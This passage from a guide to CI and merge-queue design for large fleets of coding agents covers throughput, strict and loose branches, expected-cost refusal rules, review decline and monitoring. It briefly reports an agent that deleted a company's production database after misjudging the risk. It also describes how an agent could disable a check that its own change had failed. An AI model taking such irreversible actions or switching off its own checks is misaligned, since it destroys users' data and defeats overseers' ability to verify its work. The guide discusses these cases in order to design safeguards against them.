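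Both accounts can be true, because code can almost never compile even when the error rate is stable and agents fix every error quickly. The average number of open faults is the number of new faults per hour multiplied by the hours each one lasts. If 2% of 1,000 commits an hour are faulty and each fault lasts 15 minutes, an average of five faults are open at any time. The code compiles only when none is open, and if faults arise independently, the chance of that at a given moment is e^−5, or less than 1%.

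Cursor's next system was stricter in some ways. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares it with the old one at rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database, from its manual. With Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in two hours and had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it. The new system made commits at about a seventieth of that rate, had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of a test suite that the agents hadn't been told about.

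When a worker flags a file as too large, the new system blocks commits to it until another agent has split it up. Agents also review work, and a neutral agent resolves merge conflicts. Unlike the old integrator, it handles only changes that conflict, so other changes don't have to wait for it. An agent can still break other code deliberately if it leaves a comment explaining why. Cursor changed many things at once, so it's unclear how much the stricter rules contributed. But the comparison is a good reason not to measure throughput in commits.

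### Why stricter tests helped the compiler project

Carlini had nearly the opposite problem with his 16 agents and their C compiler. Near the end of the project, new features often broke existing ones, so he added automatic tests and stricter enforcement so that new commits couldn't break working code. He gives no before-and-after figures, and he still wrote of the finished compiler that new features and fixes often broke old ones. His experience is evidence that the agents needed stricter tests, but it doesn't show how well those tests worked.

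The two projects had different kinds of errors. Lin's examples are typos and changed interfaces, which Rust's compiler reports to any agent that builds the code. Carlini's agents also wrote in Rust, but the C compiler they were writing could build without errors and still mistranslate programs. Only a good test suite catches that kind of fault, and until then other agents build on the faulty code.

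Strict rules also reduced throughput more at Cursor. The browser project grew to about 2,000 agents, so a halt could waste far more work than in a project with 16. Checks were also slow, because hundreds of agents compiling at once overloaded the machine's disk. Lin reports that the agents divided a later version into smaller packages, and that this version spent much less time compiling and ran at several times the earlier throughput. Slow builds may therefore have caused some of the delay that seemed to come from strict rules.

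The rule itself may have been part of the problem. If every commit has to leave the whole program correct, one agent's typo blocks everyone, and fixing it is the only way for any of them to continue. A relative check refuses only what the new change breaks. Chromium's *CQ*, the documentation for its merge queue, describes one:

1. The queue runs the tests with the change.
2. It reruns the groups of tests that contained a failure. If they now pass, it ignores the failure.
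3. It rebuilds the code without the change and runs the failing tests again. If they still fail, it ignores the failure, because the change didn't cause it.
4. It rejects the change if a test failed both times with the change and passed without it.

With a check like this, agents can keep working while one of them repairs the typo. But a test that already fails can't detect a new fault, and an error that stops the whole program from compiling hides nearly all new faults. The reruns also let some intermittent faults through. Chromium accepts this because it has about 20,000 flaky tests, and without reruns almost no change would pass.

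A team at OpenAI also chose loose rules for an internal product of about a million lines, all written by agents. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that very few checks could block a merge. He argues that in such a project "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but concedes that the approach would be irresponsible where throughput is low. The team merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, or about ten a day. A validator could test that many one at a time even if each run took two hours, so the delays that mattered probably came from waiting for people.

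Lopopolo's team kept some rules. Programs strictly enforced the code's structure, such as which parts could depend on which. Engineers also spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up after the agents, until the team gave most of that work to agents too.

### When to refuse

A pipeline should refuse a change when the expected harm of admitting it exceeds the expected cost of delaying a good one. If p is the chance that the change is harmful, H the cost of the harm and D the cost of the delay, the rule is to refuse when

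p × H > (1 − p) × D

Both costs need the same unit, such as minutes of lost work.

Suppose an agent wants to push to a branch that 20 agents share, without waiting 10 minutes for the full validator. There is a 2% chance that the change contains a typo that breaks the build, in which case each of the 20 agents would lose five minutes. The expected loss from pushing now is 0.02 × 100, or 2 minutes. The expected loss from waiting is 0.98 × 10, or 9.8 minutes, so the pipeline should admit the change. It should still require a compile check if that takes only 20 seconds, because the check prevents most of the harm.

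Suppose an agent wants to force-push to main a minute after fetching it. If a batch of eight changes lands every eight minutes on average, there is about a 12% chance that one has landed since the fetch, and the push would discard it. If a maintainer can then restore everything during a one-hour freeze, the 60 changes that arrive in that hour wait at least 30 minutes each on average, or 1,800 minutes in total. Weighted by the 12% chance, the expected delay from allowing the push is about 210 minutes. Refusing it means a half-hour wait for a person's approval, which is unnecessary in the 88% of cases where the push would have been harmless, so the expected delay is about 26 minutes. The pipeline should refuse, and the agent can usually make the same correction with an ordinary commit.

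The rule also helps a team decide what to do when a check gives no result. If the validator is down, the team knows only that about 2% of changes are faulty. Making a change wait an hour is then worthwhile only if a fault would lead to more than 0.98 × 60 / 0.02 minutes, or 49 hours, of lost work. A broken working branch rarely leads to that much, but a fault that reaches customers easily can.

For irreversible harm, the calculation depends on a probability too small to measure. Suppose losing a production database would set a team back 10,000 hours of work, and consulting a person takes 30 minutes. The pipeline should then refuse unless the chance of a mistake is below about 1 in 20,000. To be 95% confident of that, the team would need about 60,000 similar operations on record without a mistake. The agent's own estimate isn't a reliable replacement for that record. The agent that deleted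 PocketOS's database had guessed that only the test version was at risk. Agents should therefore have no way to perform irreversible operations, whatever reasons they give. A person can perform them from an account that agents can't use.

### A loose branch and a strict one

Applied to a whole pipeline, the rule gives each kind of write its own level of strictness.

| Type of write | What the pipeline requires | If a check gives no result |
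|---|---|---|
| To the agent's own branch | The pre-flight checks | Refuse until the agent's clone is in a known state |
| To a shared working branch | An ordinary push that passes the fast checks | Refuse if a fast check is missing, but let slow tests finish after the push |
| To the release branch | A pass from every required validator on the exact commit | Refuse |
| Anything irreversible | A person to perform it | Refuse |

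In the running example, main can remain the strict branch while the agents share a looser one ahead of it. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, instead keeps main looser and has a stricter branch follow it. PyTorch's *viable/strict CI Jobs* (2026) explains that this branch, viable/strict, can move to any commit merged to main, but only if a chosen set of test jobs passes.

The project can add a job to that set if the job failed on fewer than 10% of main's commits over the past seven days, and should remove it if the figure rises above 15%, unless a wider outage is to blame. The project also limits running time. These rules keep flaky or slow tests from holding up the release branch, but a job can also lose its ability to block the branch because the code it tests keeps breaking.

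In PyTorch, anyone with write access can stop most jobs from blocking by opening an issue with "UNSTABLE" and the job's name in the title. An agent with that access could switch off a check that its own change had failed, so only people should be able to do this. PyTorch doesn't allow it for three core jobs, and if one of them reports nothing, the viable/strict branch shouldn't move.

### The growing gap between the branches

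The weakness of this design is that the release branch can keep falling further behind. The running example produces 1.2 faulty changes an hour. If each fault lasts 30 minutes on the working branch, 0.6 faults are open on average, and the branch is free of faults 55% of the time. If each fault lasts four hours, that share falls to under 1%, and the release branch is rarely updated.

Delaying releases makes faults harder to find. A day without a release leaves 1,440 unreleased commits. Bisecting them takes 11 test runs, or nearly two hours, assuming there is only one fault.

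Data from CircleCI suggests that many teams have a similar gap. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports that the median team's throughput rose 15% in a year on feature branches, where developers work on individual changes, but fell 7% on main. In the second-quarter edition, growth on feature branches had slowed to 7.7% and main was flat. The success rate on main was 76.7%, up from 70.8% a quarter earlier but below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024. CircleCI sells testing services, so it has an interest in describing validation as the bottleneck.

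A team can measure its own gap in two ways. If the looser branch is called `work` and main only ever fast-forwards to commits from it, these commands are enough:

```bash
git fetch origin &&
git rev-list --count origin/main..origin/work &&  # unreleased commits
git log -1 --format=%cr origin/main               # age of the last released commit
```

PyTorch treats a lag of more than 24 hours as a sign of a widespread outage. A team making 60 changes an hour needs a shorter limit, perhaps four hours. Once the lag exceeds that limit, the working branch should accept only repairs, so that agents fix existing faults before adding new ones.

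If the working branch is never clean, the team can use Lin's idea and repair a snapshot on a separate branch. The repairs also have to go back to the working branch, or the next snapshot will contain the same faults.

### Human review

Human reviewers are usually the slowest part of the pipeline. In the running example, the agents produce 1,440 changes a day. Reviewing them all at 10 minutes each would take 240 hours, a full eight-hour day for 30 people.

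*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026, at a software company that set out to double merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
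| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| That reviewers approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests the company labeled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, and the company had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories.

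Other data shows a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. The typical review rate for pull requests that used AI was 8.1 percentage points below the rate for others, which stayed at about 80%. For a group it calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines fell by 64% on changes that used AI and by 54% on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review.

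If a team requires a person to approve every change, reviewers will probably approve many without reading the code, and the requirement will then let nearly everything through. It is more useful for reviewers to focus on changes to validators, schemas and permissions, on suspect batches and on irreversible operations. It is also worth reading a random sample of the other changes to estimate what the tests miss. Sampling one in 20 would mean reading 72 changes a day, which would take 12 hours of work.

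### Figures to monitor

Chromium's *monitoring_scripts* lists programs that look for false rejections and measure how long changes spend in the queue. A pipeline for agents needs both figures and a few others.

| Figure | How to measure it | What a rise may mean |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals | Rerun a random sample of refused changes several times, unedited, on the same base, and count those that pass consistently | Flaky tests, or a limit that is too tight |
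| Waiting time | Record the median and 95th percentile from submission to verdict | Too few runners, or more faults per batch |
| Time frozen | Add up the minutes and record the cause of each freeze | A fragile validator, or faults getting through |
| Escaped faults | Trace each fault found on the release branch to the change that caused it | A missing test, or a check that fails open |
| Gap between branches | Count the unreleased commits and record the age of the last released one | Repairs are too slow |
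| Approvals without comment | Divide them by all human approvals | Reviewers have too much to read |

The average wait can be short even when some waits are very long, so the 95th percentile matters. After Uber's 2024 improvements, its 95th-percentile wait was between 10 and 19 minutes for the three codebases that Juloori and colleagues measured. Chromium's target is for a typical run of each set of tests in its queue to take less than 40 minutes.

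How faults escape the queue matters as much as how many escape. Chromium's *Breakage and Flake Policy* lists several routes, including changes that bypassed the queue, changes for which the queue skipped a relevant test, and pairs of changes that conflicted. If most faults came from people bypassing the queue, more tests wouldn't help. The count also omits faults that nobody has found yet, so a low count for the latest week is weak evidence that the release branch is sound.

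A team should always judge false refusals and escaped faults together, because a pipeline could eliminate escaped faults by refusing every change, or false refusals by admitting every change. When someone proposes a new check, the team can compare the two by measuring both in minutes of work lost. A check that delays each of 1,440 changes a day by one minute adds 24 hours of waiting a day. If an escaped fault takes up 30 hours, the check has to catch at least four faults every five days to be worth keeping.
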